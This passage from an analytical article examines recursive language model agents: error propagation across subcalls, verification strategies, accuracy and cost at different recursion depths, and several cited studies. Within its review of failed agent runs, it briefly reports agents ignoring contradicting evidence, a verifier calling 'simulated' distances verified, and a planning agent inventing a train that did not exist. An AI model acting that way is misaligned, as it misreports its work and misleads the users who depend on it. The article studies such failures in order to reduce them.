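Now suppose the last three checks repeat the first, because the root pasted the first answer into their prompts or because all four rely on the same misleading passage. The four results then provide no more information than one, and the chance is 25%. The root receives four supportive replies in either case.

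A leading prompt also makes each reply weaker evidence, and a subcall that always agrees provides none. If the note about the B20 makes subcalls return "yes" 95% of the time when the boiler is to blame and 80% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio of a "yes" falls to about 1.2. Four such replies, even if they are independent, raise the probability that the boiler is to blame from 10% to only 18%.

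### When errors cancel out

Errors in separate calls can cancel out, so more calls don't always mean more error. Suppose that 100 of the 300 letters are complaints, and that subcalls miss 6% of the complaints and wrongly label 3% of the other letters as complaints. On average they miss six complaints and add six false ones, so the expected count is still 100. If the errors are independent, the count will typically be within three or four of the truth, although about twelve labels are wrong. By the formula for chains, this run would almost certainly fail, but that formula applies only if the user needs every label to be right.

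The errors cancel only if they fall in both directions. If a misleading note makes subcalls miss only 1% of the complaints but mislabel 15% of the other letters, the expected count is 99 + 30 = 129. Reading three thousand letters instead of three hundred wouldn't help, because the count would still be about 29% too high.

Majority voting has a similar condition. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, which Maloyan uses to justify committees of models, a majority becomes more accurate as it grows if its members err independently and each is right more than half the time. Three independent calls that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 35%.

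### What failed runs look like

Errors in real agent runs tend to start early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection in which teams of agents answer research questions. In those runs, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later (mean 17.9, maximum 126).

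The symptom was usually the step that produced the final answer or the point where the run stopped. The distance therefore measures how long the agents had to catch the error, which may have been visible long before that.

The agents usually had the means to catch the error. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 32 of those the contradiction was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the contradiction in only seven runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

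Agents responded to the error in 34 runs, usually by retrying or writing a new plan, but they never fully removed it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

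In CaptainAgent, one of the systems, a manager assembles a group of experts and writes them a brief. In ten runs the manager garbled the task or substituted a different one, so the experts never received the real question. This failure is especially relevant to recursion because it is the same problem as a child call that can't challenge its prompt, and it occurred in a system that people have used.

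None of the 95 runs was an RLM run. Claude, Anthropic's model, read every run and filled in the records, and Wang and colleagues had no human labels to check most of its judgements against. They also didn't draw the sample at random. Most importantly, they studied only failures, so the sample can't show whether successful agents also ignore contradictory evidence or catch most of their errors.

Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method in *PIVOT*, which studied agents that plan trips and shopping under many requirements. When they traced failures backwards, the most common cause, in 44–47% of cases, was that the agent had retrieved evidence and then ignored it. A stricter check used fixed rules to compare travel plans with the agent's search results and found a contradiction in 27 of 112 failed runs. In all 27, the agent had already retrieved the correct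 value, and the wrong one first appeared when it wrote the final plan.

They also found that the models did almost no explicit reasoning at that stage. With the default settings, 99.2% of the steps that wrote a final plan used no reasoning tokens. An RLM's root also has to combine many results at the end of a run, so it could have the same weakness, although code can do some of the combining.

However, the result reversed on GAIA, whose questions require searching the web and reading files. There, the agent usually failed because it never found the evidence it needed. Ignored evidence is probably the larger problem when a tool reliably returns the right data, as it did in the travel tasks, while missing evidence is probably the larger one when the agent has to search. An RLM working through a large archive can easily have both problems.

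*Contextual Drag* (2026) partly explains why an agent would keep a belief that its own input contradicts. In its experiments, a model whose context contained a wrong solution tended to make errors with a similar structure in its next attempt, even when the context explicitly marked the solution as wrong. Training the model against this effect and cleaning up the context both helped, but neither restored the performance the model had without the wrong solution.

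When a parent retries a failed task by sending a child the failed attempt with a warning not to repeat it, the attempt may still lead the child to the same mistake. A fresh call with only the question and the source text avoids that influence.

### The case for discarding the working

A model that reasons in one long chain also builds on its earlier errors, and every false step stays in its context, so these problems don't show that recursion is worse. In the design of Yang and colleagues, the child's working disappears when the child returns, so any wrong approaches it tried before finding the right one never enter the parent's context. *Contextual Drag* gives a reason to think this helps.

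Yang and colleagues also found experimental support for recursion. They trained a small model to evaluate Go positions on a 4×4 board, and the recursive version outperformed both ordinary step-by-step reasoning and a method that manages everything in one context. But an exact solver had generated its training examples, so the model learned from correct divisions of the problem and correct answers. A root that has to choose its own way to divide 300 letters has no such examples to learn from.

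Deleting the child's reasoning helps most when the child recovers from its mistakes before it answers. When it doesn't, the parent receives the wrong conclusion without the reasoning that might have exposed it. A long chain keeps the faulty step visible, where the agent could still catch it later. Agents seldom caught such errors in the 95 failed runs, though, so the loss may be small in practice. A better compromise is for the child to return a short quotation from the source with its answer, so that the parent has something to check without reading all the reasoning.

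### Checking an answer before reusing it

The main remedy is to check each answer before another call depends on it. The most relevant test is on the long reasoning problems of LongCoT-mini. The hints that Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 as an RLM tell the root to:

- ask a subcall to list the steps and show which depend on which, without solving any of them
- send each step to a subcall once the answers it needs are ready
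- check every answer before using it, either by asking again in different words and accepting the result only if both answers agree, or by testing whether its size, sign and units are plausible
- store the checked answers and assemble the final one by looking them up, without doing any mathematics itself

They also gave the model an adapted version without the instructions on subcalls and had it work alone. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

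| System | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with adapted hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, depth 1, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM did far worse than the model alone in mathematics and computer science. The root probably used code for steps that it should have given to subcalls. The hints suggest this, since they include repeated warnings against writing code to solve the problems and a claim that models which "just think harder in the REPL" score about 0%. Relying on code would do little harm in chess and logic, where a program can often search through the possibilities.

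The hints raised the RLM's score in every subject, but they lowered GPT-5.2's overall score when it worked alone. Advice on dividing a problem seems to help only if the model can isolate the parts. In mathematics, however, GPT-5.2 alone with hints scored 37.0, higher than the RLM with or without them.

We can't attribute the whole rise from 50.6 to 65.6 to checking, because the hints also change how the root divides the problem, where the reasoning happens and where the answers are kept. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the checking rule separately or report how often the root followed it.

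The root may not always have checked answers before passing them on. The sample code in the hints puts each reply straight into the store of "verified" answers and moves on to the next steps. The check comes later, as a written instruction that the root has to turn into code. The code also instructs each subcall to use the earlier values "EXACTLY, do not recompute" and to return only the final value. This prevents accidental changes to a correct number, but it leaves a subcall no way to report that a number it received must be wrong. A root that copied the sample code unchanged would label unchecked answers as verified and pass them to later steps.

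*PIVOT* provides better evidence for the value of checking, though in agents that don't use recursion. The method adds four stages to an ordinary agent: writing a plan, inspecting progress, revising the plan when something fails, and checking the final answer against every requirement. Zhang, Popa and colleagues removed one stage at a time on the travel tasks, with Qwen3-235B and four Claude models. Removing the final check lowered the average score the most, from 63.8 to 50.5, which is below the ordinary agent's 53.1.

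The quality of a check matters as much as having one. On shopping tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.8% when it judged its own work. It scored 98.3% when it received feedback based on the benchmark's exact rules, which listed the requirements it had missed but not how to meet them. Opus 4.6 could fix nearly every mistake once it knew about it, but had trouble finding mistakes on its own. An RLM should therefore check with ordinary code wherever it can, such as by testing whether ten letters produced ten labels or whether a date falls within the right year.

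Checks can also do harm by raising false alarms. Zhang, Popa and colleagues tested a rival method whose critic reviews an agent's work and suggests corrections. The share of flagged problems that were real fell from 99% with the weakest model to 49% with the strongest. Of the critic's 95 mistaken corrections to Opus 4.6's work, 40 lowered the score. A parent call shouldn't replace an answer just because a check flags a problem. It can make a third call or go back to the source.

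### Asking again without giving the answer away

When no exact rule exists, models have to do the checking, and their errors should be as independent as possible. In blind re-asking, the second subcall receives the question and the source text but not the first answer or the hypothesis behind it. The parent then compares the two answers.

Suppose a chain has ten steps and each goes wrong 5% of the time. Without checks, the chain fails about 40% of the time. Now suppose the parent runs every query twice and accepts only matching answers. If the errors are independent, the chain fails less than 3% of the time, even if two wrong answers always match. But if half of the errors come from something that causes the same error in both calls, such as an ambiguous sentence, about 2.5% of steps still go wrong and the chain fails about 22% of the time. Each step also takes at least two calls instead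 of one.

Rewording the question may remove some of the shared errors, and using a different model may remove more. Maloyan tested deliberate attacks on models that judge other models' answers. The attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against the small model Gemma-3-4B alone, and 19.3% against a committee of seven different models. The result supports using a mixture of models, although ordinary mistakes may not behave like deliberate attacks.

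Neither change helps if the source text is misleading or incomplete. The second call then needs a different source, which GPT-5's checks on query 74 lacked. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the 95 failed runs. They estimated that an independent judge could have caught 74% of the failures, but only if it read the evidence that the working agent had left unused. They didn't rerun the agents with such a judge, so they didn't measure how many runs it would have saved.

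### Neutral questions and permission to find nothing

A neutral prompt costs nothing extra. In the boiler example, the root could drop the note and ask this instead:

```
ask = """For each letter, give the main subject of the complaint.
If it concerns a product, give the model only if the letter names it.
Otherwise write "not stated".
"""
```

The code can then count how many letters mention the B20. If only two do, the root's guess fails at once. Sometimes a subcall does need a hypothesis, for example to look for a particular fault that customers describe in different ways. The root can then state the hypothesis as a guess, say that it came from two letters, and ask for evidence for and against it.

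The option to answer "not stated" or "not found" matters most when the source lacks the answer. One of the trips in *PIVOT* shows what can happen without it. The user wanted a train between six and seven in the morning, but the search returned only one train, at 16:30, and the agent invented another at 06:40. The false train disrupted the rest of the day's schedule, which ended up with a visit to a scenic area 35 minutes after it had closed. If the agent had recorded "no morning train found", it would have known to search again. It did so in a later correction and repaired most of the plan.

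Zhang and colleagues include a version of this in one of their RLM examples, which tells subcalls to answer only if the evidence makes them confident. The effect could be large in a search with many chunks. Suppose that permission to answer "not found" cuts the false-alarm rate in the thousand-chunk search from 1% to 0.1%, but makes subcalls more cautious, so they miss the true match 20% of the time instead of 5%. About 44% of the reported matches are then real, up from 9%.

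The root also has to interpret "not found" as meaning only that the answer wasn't in the text the subcall received. If the root selected that text with a keyword search, thirty "not found" replies may just mean that it searched for the wrong words.

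## What deeper recursion does to accuracy

At depth 2 or more, the root can give a child its own code session by calling `rlm_query`. If the root uses a plain subcall to count how many of 80 letters are complaints, the subcall has to label and count them in one pass. A child with a code session can send the letters to further subcalls in batches, check that every letter has a label and repeat any batch that failed. But it can also fail in any way a root can, for example by searching for the wrong words, writing code that doesn't run or returning the wrong variable. Whether the extra depth raises or lowers accuracy depends on the model and the task.

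### Scores at depths 0 to 3

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder with four different limits on recursion depth:

| Root model | Depth limit | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
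| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Beyond depth 1, GPT-5 gained a lot on OOLONG-Pairs and little elsewhere. Its score rose from 91.3 to 92.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, which is one more correct answer out of 150, and from 56.0 to 58.0 on OOLONG, which is one more out of 50. On CodeQA it gained four points at depth 2 and lost eight at depth 3.

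Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gain on OOLONG-Pairs. One possible reason is that a child with a code session can check its labels before returning them, and in this test a single wrong label can cause many errors in the answer. If 100 users meet the condition, wrongly adding one more creates 100 false pairs.

The test has only 20 queries, though, and the table doesn't include the spread of the scores. If a single query's score typically differs from the average by 30 points, the gap between two 20-query averages has a standard error of about 9.5 points. The rise from 58.0 to 76.0 would then be suggestive but not conclusive, at just under two standard errors. The score also rose at every step from depth 0 to depth 3, which strengthens the evidence.

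Deeper recursion lowered Qwen3-Coder's scores on two benchmarks and raised them on a third. On OOLONG, it fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, below the 36.0 it scored without an RLM, then rose to 32.0 at depth 3. Its CodeQA score fell with each extra level. On BrowseComp-Plus, it rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.0 at depth 2 and 68.7 at depth 3.

The evidence that depth helped Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus is much stronger than the evidence that it hurt on OOLONG. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, p, of a gap at least as large as the one observed if two conditions have the same accuracy. For the rise on BrowseComp-Plus from 67 to 103 correct answers out of 150, p is far below 0.001. For the fall on OOLONG between depths 1 and 2, p is about 0.04 if we treat the scores as 24 and 13 correct answers out of 50.

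A run can use fewer levels than the depth limit allows, because the root doesn't have to call the levels below it. Raising the limit to 2 or more also changes the prompt, which then describes `rlm_query` and recommends it for subtasks that need splitting or several steps. Zhang and colleagues' counts of subcalls cover only depth 1, so they don't show how often a run used a second or third level. If few runs used a third level, much of the difference between the scores at depths 2 and 3 could be chance.

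### Do syntax errors explain the losses?

Zhang and colleagues blame Qwen3-Coder's losses on syntax errors, such as a missing bracket that stops a block of code from running. Its depth-1 runs contained many more of these than GPT-5's, even when they reached the right answer. They argue that at higher depths, child agents make the same errors in their own code sessions and return failed outputs to their parents.

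After a syntax error, the session prints an error message, and the model can correct the code on its next turn. A child that finishes with the wrong output does more damage, and Qwen3-Coder often made this mistake as a root. An RLM can end with `FINAL(...)`, which returns the text in the brackets, or with `FINAL_VAR(...)`, which returns the contents of a variable. Suppose a child counts 12 complaints and stores the number in `total`. If it then writes `FINAL(total)`, its parent receives the word "total" instead of 12.

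Zhang and colleagues found many such mistakes when they collected Qwen3-Coder runs to train a smaller model. The model misused `FINAL` in 16% of turns and `FINAL_VAR` in 13%. They also saw models return a plan as the final answer. A person who asked for a number would notice this at once, but a parent call's code may store the plan and continue.

All this makes their explanation plausible, but they haven't tested it directly. Their chart of syntax errors covers only depth 1, where subcalls have no code session and so can't make syntax errors. It shows that Qwen3-Coder's root often writes faulty code, but not whether the faults spread. Their appendix on failed runs compares the number of subcalls in correct and incorrect runs, also only at depth 1. Neither analysis traces an error from a child to its parent.

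The explanation also does not easily account for the result on BrowseComp-Plus, where Qwen3-Coder's score rose by 24 points even though its children could write code there too. Zhang and colleagues say that higher depths perform worse "on average", but the average of Qwen3-Coder's four scores fell only from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.5 at depth 3. Without BrowseComp-Plus, the average fell from 42.4 to 32.4.

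Syntax errors could still be part of the explanation if a failed child does more harm in some tasks than in others. Suppose each child independently has a 10% chance of returning nothing useful. A count split among ten children is complete only 35% of the time, because it needs all ten. If two children could each find the right article, the search fails only when both children fail, about 1% of the time. Broken code would then lower accuracy on OOLONG far more than on BrowseComp-Plus.

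Deeper recursion should also help on BrowseComp-Plus, because its questions need several lookups. A plain subcall can't search for the next clue after reading a document, but a child with a code session can if the parent gives it enough documents to search. Plain subcalls did not help Qwen3-Coder on this benchmark, where it scored 46.0 without them and 44.7 with them. Its score improved only when its children could run code.

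To check this, researchers could record the errors at each level of the depth-2 and depth-3 runs and see whether the wrong OOLONG answers came from runs in which a child call failed. They could also repeat the comparison on newer models, since GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder both date from 2025 and the GPT-5.2 runs on LongCoT-mini stopped at depth 1. If faulty code is the main problem, a model that writes better code should lose less accuracy from extra depth.

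### Wang's reproduction

Wang repeated part of the experiment in March 2026 with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Each model answered 20 S-NIAH questions and 20 OOLONG questions once in each condition. The OOLONG inputs ranged from 1,024 to 65,536 tokens, so even the longest was half the length of those in the original test. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Benchmark | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
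|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2 | S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 | OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The runs also became much slower. DeepSeek's average time on an S-NIAH question rose from 3.6 seconds when the model ran alone to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. Kimi K2's average time peaked at 545.5 seconds, also at depth 2. Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink" and gives three failures from the logs as examples.

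In the first, DeepSeek, running at recursion depth 2, answered an S-NIAH question with the list 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. The right answer was a number hidden in the text. The numbers DeepSeek gave are the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics, the numbers of protons or neutrons that make a nucleus especially stable. Wang thinks deep recursion made the model abandon the text and answer from memory.

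The question may have been faulty. An S-NIAH question normally asks for the special magic number for a particular key, such as the random word pair "ossified-formal". The question in the log asks for "all the special magic numbers for unknown". "Unknown" looks like a placeholder a program inserts when it can't find the real key.

If Wang's script did lose the key, the mistake would hurt an RLM more than a model working alone. A model that reads the whole text can still notice the only magic number in it, but code that searches for "unknown" may not find the right sentence. A child that received this question without the text would have little besides physics to base its answer on. It's unclear from the log whether the key was lost, so the example is weak evidence that depth caused the error.

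In the second failure, Kimi K2 worked on an OOLONG question for 1,223.6 seconds and then returned Python code that would print the answer, although the question required the form "Answer: number". The code set `abbreviation_count` to 5, which may have been the right number. This happened at depth 1, and Wang reports that Kimi K2 often returned code like this at both depths.

The third failure came on an OOLONG question about which of two labels was more common. At depth 2, DeepSeek spent 741.5 seconds writing out its labels, counts and comparisons instead of giving a short answer. According to Wang, it also kept making calls to check answers it already had. Zhang and colleagues saw similar behavior at depth 1, where Qwen3-Coder regenerated a finished list of pairs five times. Models can therefore return code or check repeatedly at depth 1, though a second level of recursion gives them more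 opportunities to do so.

### How much Wang's results can show

With 20 questions per condition, only large differences can be distinguished from chance. DeepSeek's accuracy on S-NIAH fell from 100% alone to 70% at depth 2 (p ≈ 0.02). The comparison relevant to extra depth is the fall from 85% at depth 1 to 70% at depth 2 (p ≈ 0.45). Each condition used the same questions, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but p would still be 0.25 in the most favorable case, where DeepSeek missed at depth 2 every question it had missed at depth 1.

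The other comparisons between depths 1 and 2 are no clearer. Kimi K2's S-NIAH score didn't change, and its OOLONG score fell from 60.0 to 55.0, a difference of one question. An experiment needs about 350 questions at each depth to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 70% accuracy. Wang acknowledges the single run but argues that the effects are large enough for the conclusions to be robust. That argument is reasonable for the difference between DeepSeek alone and at depth 2 on S-NIAH, but not for the difference in accuracy between depths 1 and 2.

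DeepSeek's rise on OOLONG from 0% to 42.1% is also hard to interpret. In an early run that scored zero, Wang found that the model had worked out the answers but wrapped them in long explanations instead of using the required format. Much of the apparent gain from recursion may therefore come from better formatting. Wang attributes the zero to formatting failures "under recursive abstraction", but the model scored zero when running without recursion.

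At first, every Kimi K2 run at depths 1 and 2 failed because the RLM software couldn't handle the tags around the model's reasoning. Wang fixed this by removing the tags before the software read each reply.

The increase in time is more striking than the change in accuracy, but its cause is unclear. DeepSeek's average token use on S-NIAH fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, while its average time almost quadrupled. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early and others got stuck in a series of small calls. Or the model may have read less and written more, which would take longer because models write tokens much more slowly than they read them.

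Run time also depends on how the software schedules model calls. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each call had to wait for the previous one to finish. Their library, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, can now run several child sessions in parallel, which should shorten runs where those sessions don't depend on one another.

Wang's results give good reason not to use an RLM when a model can already do the task alone. Without one, both models found every hidden number, and Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on the shorter OOLONG inputs. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5 consistently did better as an RLM only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens.

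### What the theorem promises

The strongest argument for deep recursion is the proof by Yang and colleagues that it can exponentially reduce the context a model needs at any one time. They show how a recursive model can simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes a long tape one cell at a time.

Suppose a model has to work out what a certain cell holds after a million steps. The answer depends only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, provided each cell's record includes whether the machine is reading it and in what state. A call can therefore make three child calls about the earlier step, each of which makes three more, until they reach the starting tape. Each call needs only the original input, its children's answers and two numbers identifying the step and the cell, rather than the whole tape. A number up to a million takes only about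 20 binary digits, so a very long computation can fit into a small context.

Saving context this way requires much deeper recursion and many more calls. A million steps need about a million nested levels. The calls also repeat each other's work, because neighbouring cells depend on many of the same earlier cells. Without stored answers, tracing one cell back through just 20 steps takes about 5.2 billion calls to answer only 441 different questions. Storing each answer for reuse removes the repetition, but Yang and colleagues' basic model doesn't do this.

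The exponential saving also requires the depth to grow with the problem. They prove that with any fixed number of levels, recursion is no more powerful than a single context that regularly summarises its earlier work. The proof doesn't apply exactly to an RLM, whose code session can store large amounts of data outside the model's context, but it gives no reason to expect depth 3 to beat depth 1.

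Most importantly, the model in the proof asks the right question at every step and never makes a mistake. A general-purpose model with a page of instructions has to decide how to divide the problem itself, and it may choose badly, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on LongCoT-mini without hints.

### What training changes

Training can teach a model how to divide a problem, at least when the examples show a good way to do it. Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether any combination of true and false variables satisfies a set of rules. In each call, the model either answers or gives one more variable a value and passes the simpler problem to a child call. If the child finds no solution, the parent tries the opposite value.

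The trained model got 98% of the easy puzzles right, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones, though it had seen no hard puzzles in training. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model without this training, scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so 64% is a modest result. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of recursion from the effect of training, because it included no small model trained to solve the same puzzles in a single context.

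Their Go experiment did make that comparison, and the recursive model's advantage was largest on searches longer than those in training. It reproduced the whole search correctly in 38.5% of these cases, compared with 1.0% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 5.6% for a model that could erase earlier work from its single context.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why recursion might help with longer problems in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained small models from scratch on nested arithmetic such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit of each result. One model read the full record of the calculation at every step, while the other read only the part it was working on. When the second model squared 4, for example, it didn't see the surrounding addition.

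Both models were nearly perfect on calculations no longer than those in training. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the recursive model scored 99.6% and the full-record model 14.2%. Beyond five times the limit, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%. The recursive model also remained accurate when calls nested more than twice as deeply as in training.

The researchers planted misleading clues to find out why the full-record model failed. In one test, a value returned by an inner call always matched the final answer during training but not afterwards. The full-record model gave that value as its answer 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. The recursive model couldn't see that value while working out the final answer, and it was right 87.3% of the time. A separate context can therefore stop a model from learning a shortcut.

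These results suggest that errors don't have to grow quickly with depth. However, as in the Go experiment, the training examples showed the models how to divide each problem, and each child received everything it needed. If the root of a prompted RLM doesn't give a child the source text or an important condition, the child's isolation also prevents it from finding what is missing.

Zhang and colleagues built a more practical system, RLM-Qwen3-8B, by training the small model Qwen3-8B on runs in which Qwen3-Coder worked as an RLM. They collected 2,250 runs on long-document tasks and removed those that scored zero or ended after one turn, along with turns too long for the small model. They also corrected common mistakes in how Qwen3-Coder used `FINAL` and `FINAL_VAR`, which greatly improved the trained model. Each training example paired the history of a run up to one of the root's turns with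 what the root wrote next.

The training improved Qwen3-8B's performance as an RLM by a median of 28.3% across the four main benchmarks, although the training tasks came from a different collection. It also made runs more than three times faster, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to better decisions and fewer mistakes. Some of the gain may come from learning to return answers correctly rather than from dividing problems better.

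Zhang and colleagues trained only the root's behavior in RLM-Qwen3-8B, reasoning that a plain subcall is an ordinary question to a model. This makes sense at depth 1, but at depth 2 the root's subcalls have code sessions too and need the same skills as the root. Training could therefore help at every level. They compared RLM-Qwen3-8B with the untrained model only at depth 1, so their results don't show whether it does.

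## How subcalls multiply the cost

An extra level of recursion can multiply the number of model calls by a hundred, even if it doesn't improve the answer. The added cost depends on how much text each call reads, how often the agent rereads its own history and how readily the model makes subcalls.

### From 105 calls to 10,505

Suppose a root takes five turns to finish a job, and its code starts 20 subcalls on each turn. Each turn is one call to the model, so the root makes five calls, and its fan-out is 100. At depth 1, each subcall is also a single call, so the job takes 105 calls in total.

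At depth 2, the 100 children can delegate too. If every child also takes five turns and starts 20 subcalls on each, it needs 105 calls of its own, and the run needs 5 + 100 × 105 = 10,505. With T turns and a fan-out of F, the rule is:

```
calls(0) = 1                        (a plain subcall)
calls(d) = T + F × calls(d − 1)
```

A third level brings the total to 1,050,505 calls. At a tenth of a cent per call, runs with one, two and three levels would cost about 11 cents, $10.50 and $1,050.

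The rule assumes that every child delegates as much as the root does. If only ten of the root's 100 subcalls open a code session and the other 90 are plain calls, the depth-2 total is 1,145.

More calls don't always mean much more text, either. The 300 customer letters total 135,000 tokens however the root divides them. If the instructions in each prompt take 100 tokens, 30 subcalls process 138,000 tokens in total and 300 subcalls process 165,000, so ten times as many calls add only 20%. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and background in each prompt, the totals are 195,000 and 735,000, so small calls are wasteful mainly when each one repeats long instructions or background.

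### Paying for the same text again

An agent that works in turns usually sends its whole history to the model again on every turn. If the first turn reads s tokens and each turn adds c tokens to the history, the total input over T turns is:

```
input tokens = T × s + c × T × (T − 1) / 2
```

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. An RLM keeps c small by shortening what its code prints, but this only slows the growth.

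Prompt caching makes the repeated text cheaper. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier work on them. According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, a guide to its coding agent, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price, and writing one to the cache costs up to twice the normal price. The table below uses the maximum write price and sets s and c to 2,000 tokens. The last column shows how many tokens the cached cost would buy at the normal input price.

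| Turns | Input tokens | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30,000 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 110,000 | 49,000 |
| 20 | 420,000 | 118,000 |
| 40 | 1,640,000 | 316,000 |

Caching saves little on the subcalls that read the letters, because each receives different text. They can share at most the cached instructions, and only if the code puts those first in the prompt.

Recursion can reduce the number of tokens an agent rereads. Suppose the root hands a 40-turn job to four children that take ten turns each, and spends five turns on coordination. The total is 470,000 input tokens instead of 1,640,000, because no child rereads the others' work. With caching the saving is smaller, 218,000 against 316,000. Yang and colleagues argue that recursion also reduces computation, because a model working in a single context attends to everything before each new token, while a recursive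 model attends only to the call in progress. The saving depends on dividing the work cleanly, since children that repeat each other's searches can erase it.

Measurements on ordinary coding agents confirm that rereading is the main cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real programming problems, with an agent that carried its full history forward. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. These agents did not use recursion, so the figures describe what a single agent spends before it delegates.

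### A shorter wait for the same bill

Token count, monetary cost and running time can change independently. Monetary cost depends on which model processes the tokens, which is why Zhang and colleagues paired GPT-5 with the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Running time depends on which calls must wait for others to finish. The DeepSeek run in Wang's reproduction that took 741.5 seconds produced only 11,715 tokens.

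Suppose each of the root's five turns takes ten seconds and each of its 100 subcalls takes five. If the subcalls run one after another, the user waits 550 seconds. If the 20 subcalls in each turn run at the same time, the wait falls to 75 seconds. Both versions make the same 105 calls and read the same text, so they cost the same.

Running subcalls in parallel saves less time if a few of them are slow. If one subcall in 20 takes a minute, 64% of batches of 20 will contain at least one slow call, and the root has to wait for it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this problem in a commercial product, where a lead agent waits for each set of subagents to finish before continuing. Running subagents and their tools in parallel still cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

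In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models to delegate through a function that can start several child agents at once. On tasks with independent parts, their recursive agents finished up to 2.5 times as fast as agents working alone. Parallel calls can't save time when each step needs the result of the last, as when each subcall reads one chapter of a novel using notes from the earlier chapters.

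### What the RLM runs cost

Zhang and colleagues report the average cost of a run in dollars, with the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the costs vary. Each entry below gives the mean and then the SD:

| Root model | Depth limit | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Model alone | 0.13 ± 0.07 | – | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0.18 ± 0.56 | 0.44 ± 0.90 | 0.37 ± 0.42 | 0.69 ± 1.16 |
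| GPT-5 | 1 | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 1.22 | 0.43 ± 0.85 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.15 ± 0.30 | 0.55 ± 0.69 | 1.10 ± 3.25 | 0.33 ± 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.15 ± 0.27 | 0.51 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.54 | 0.39 ± 0.32 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Model alone | 0.13 ± 0.08 | – | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 0.18 ± 0.58 | 0.82 ± 0.69 | 0.32 ± 0.13 | 1.77 ± 1.23 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 1 | 0.92 ± 1.23 | 0.84 ± 0.63 | 0.61 ± 0.49 | 1.02 ± 0.52 |
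| Qwen3-Coder | 2 | 1.88 ± 3.30 | 1.05 ± 0.67 | 1.03 ± 1.65 | 1.61 ± 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3 | 1.65 ± 1.63 | 1.10 ± 0.80 | 0.80 ± 1.03 | 1.67 ± 1.21 |

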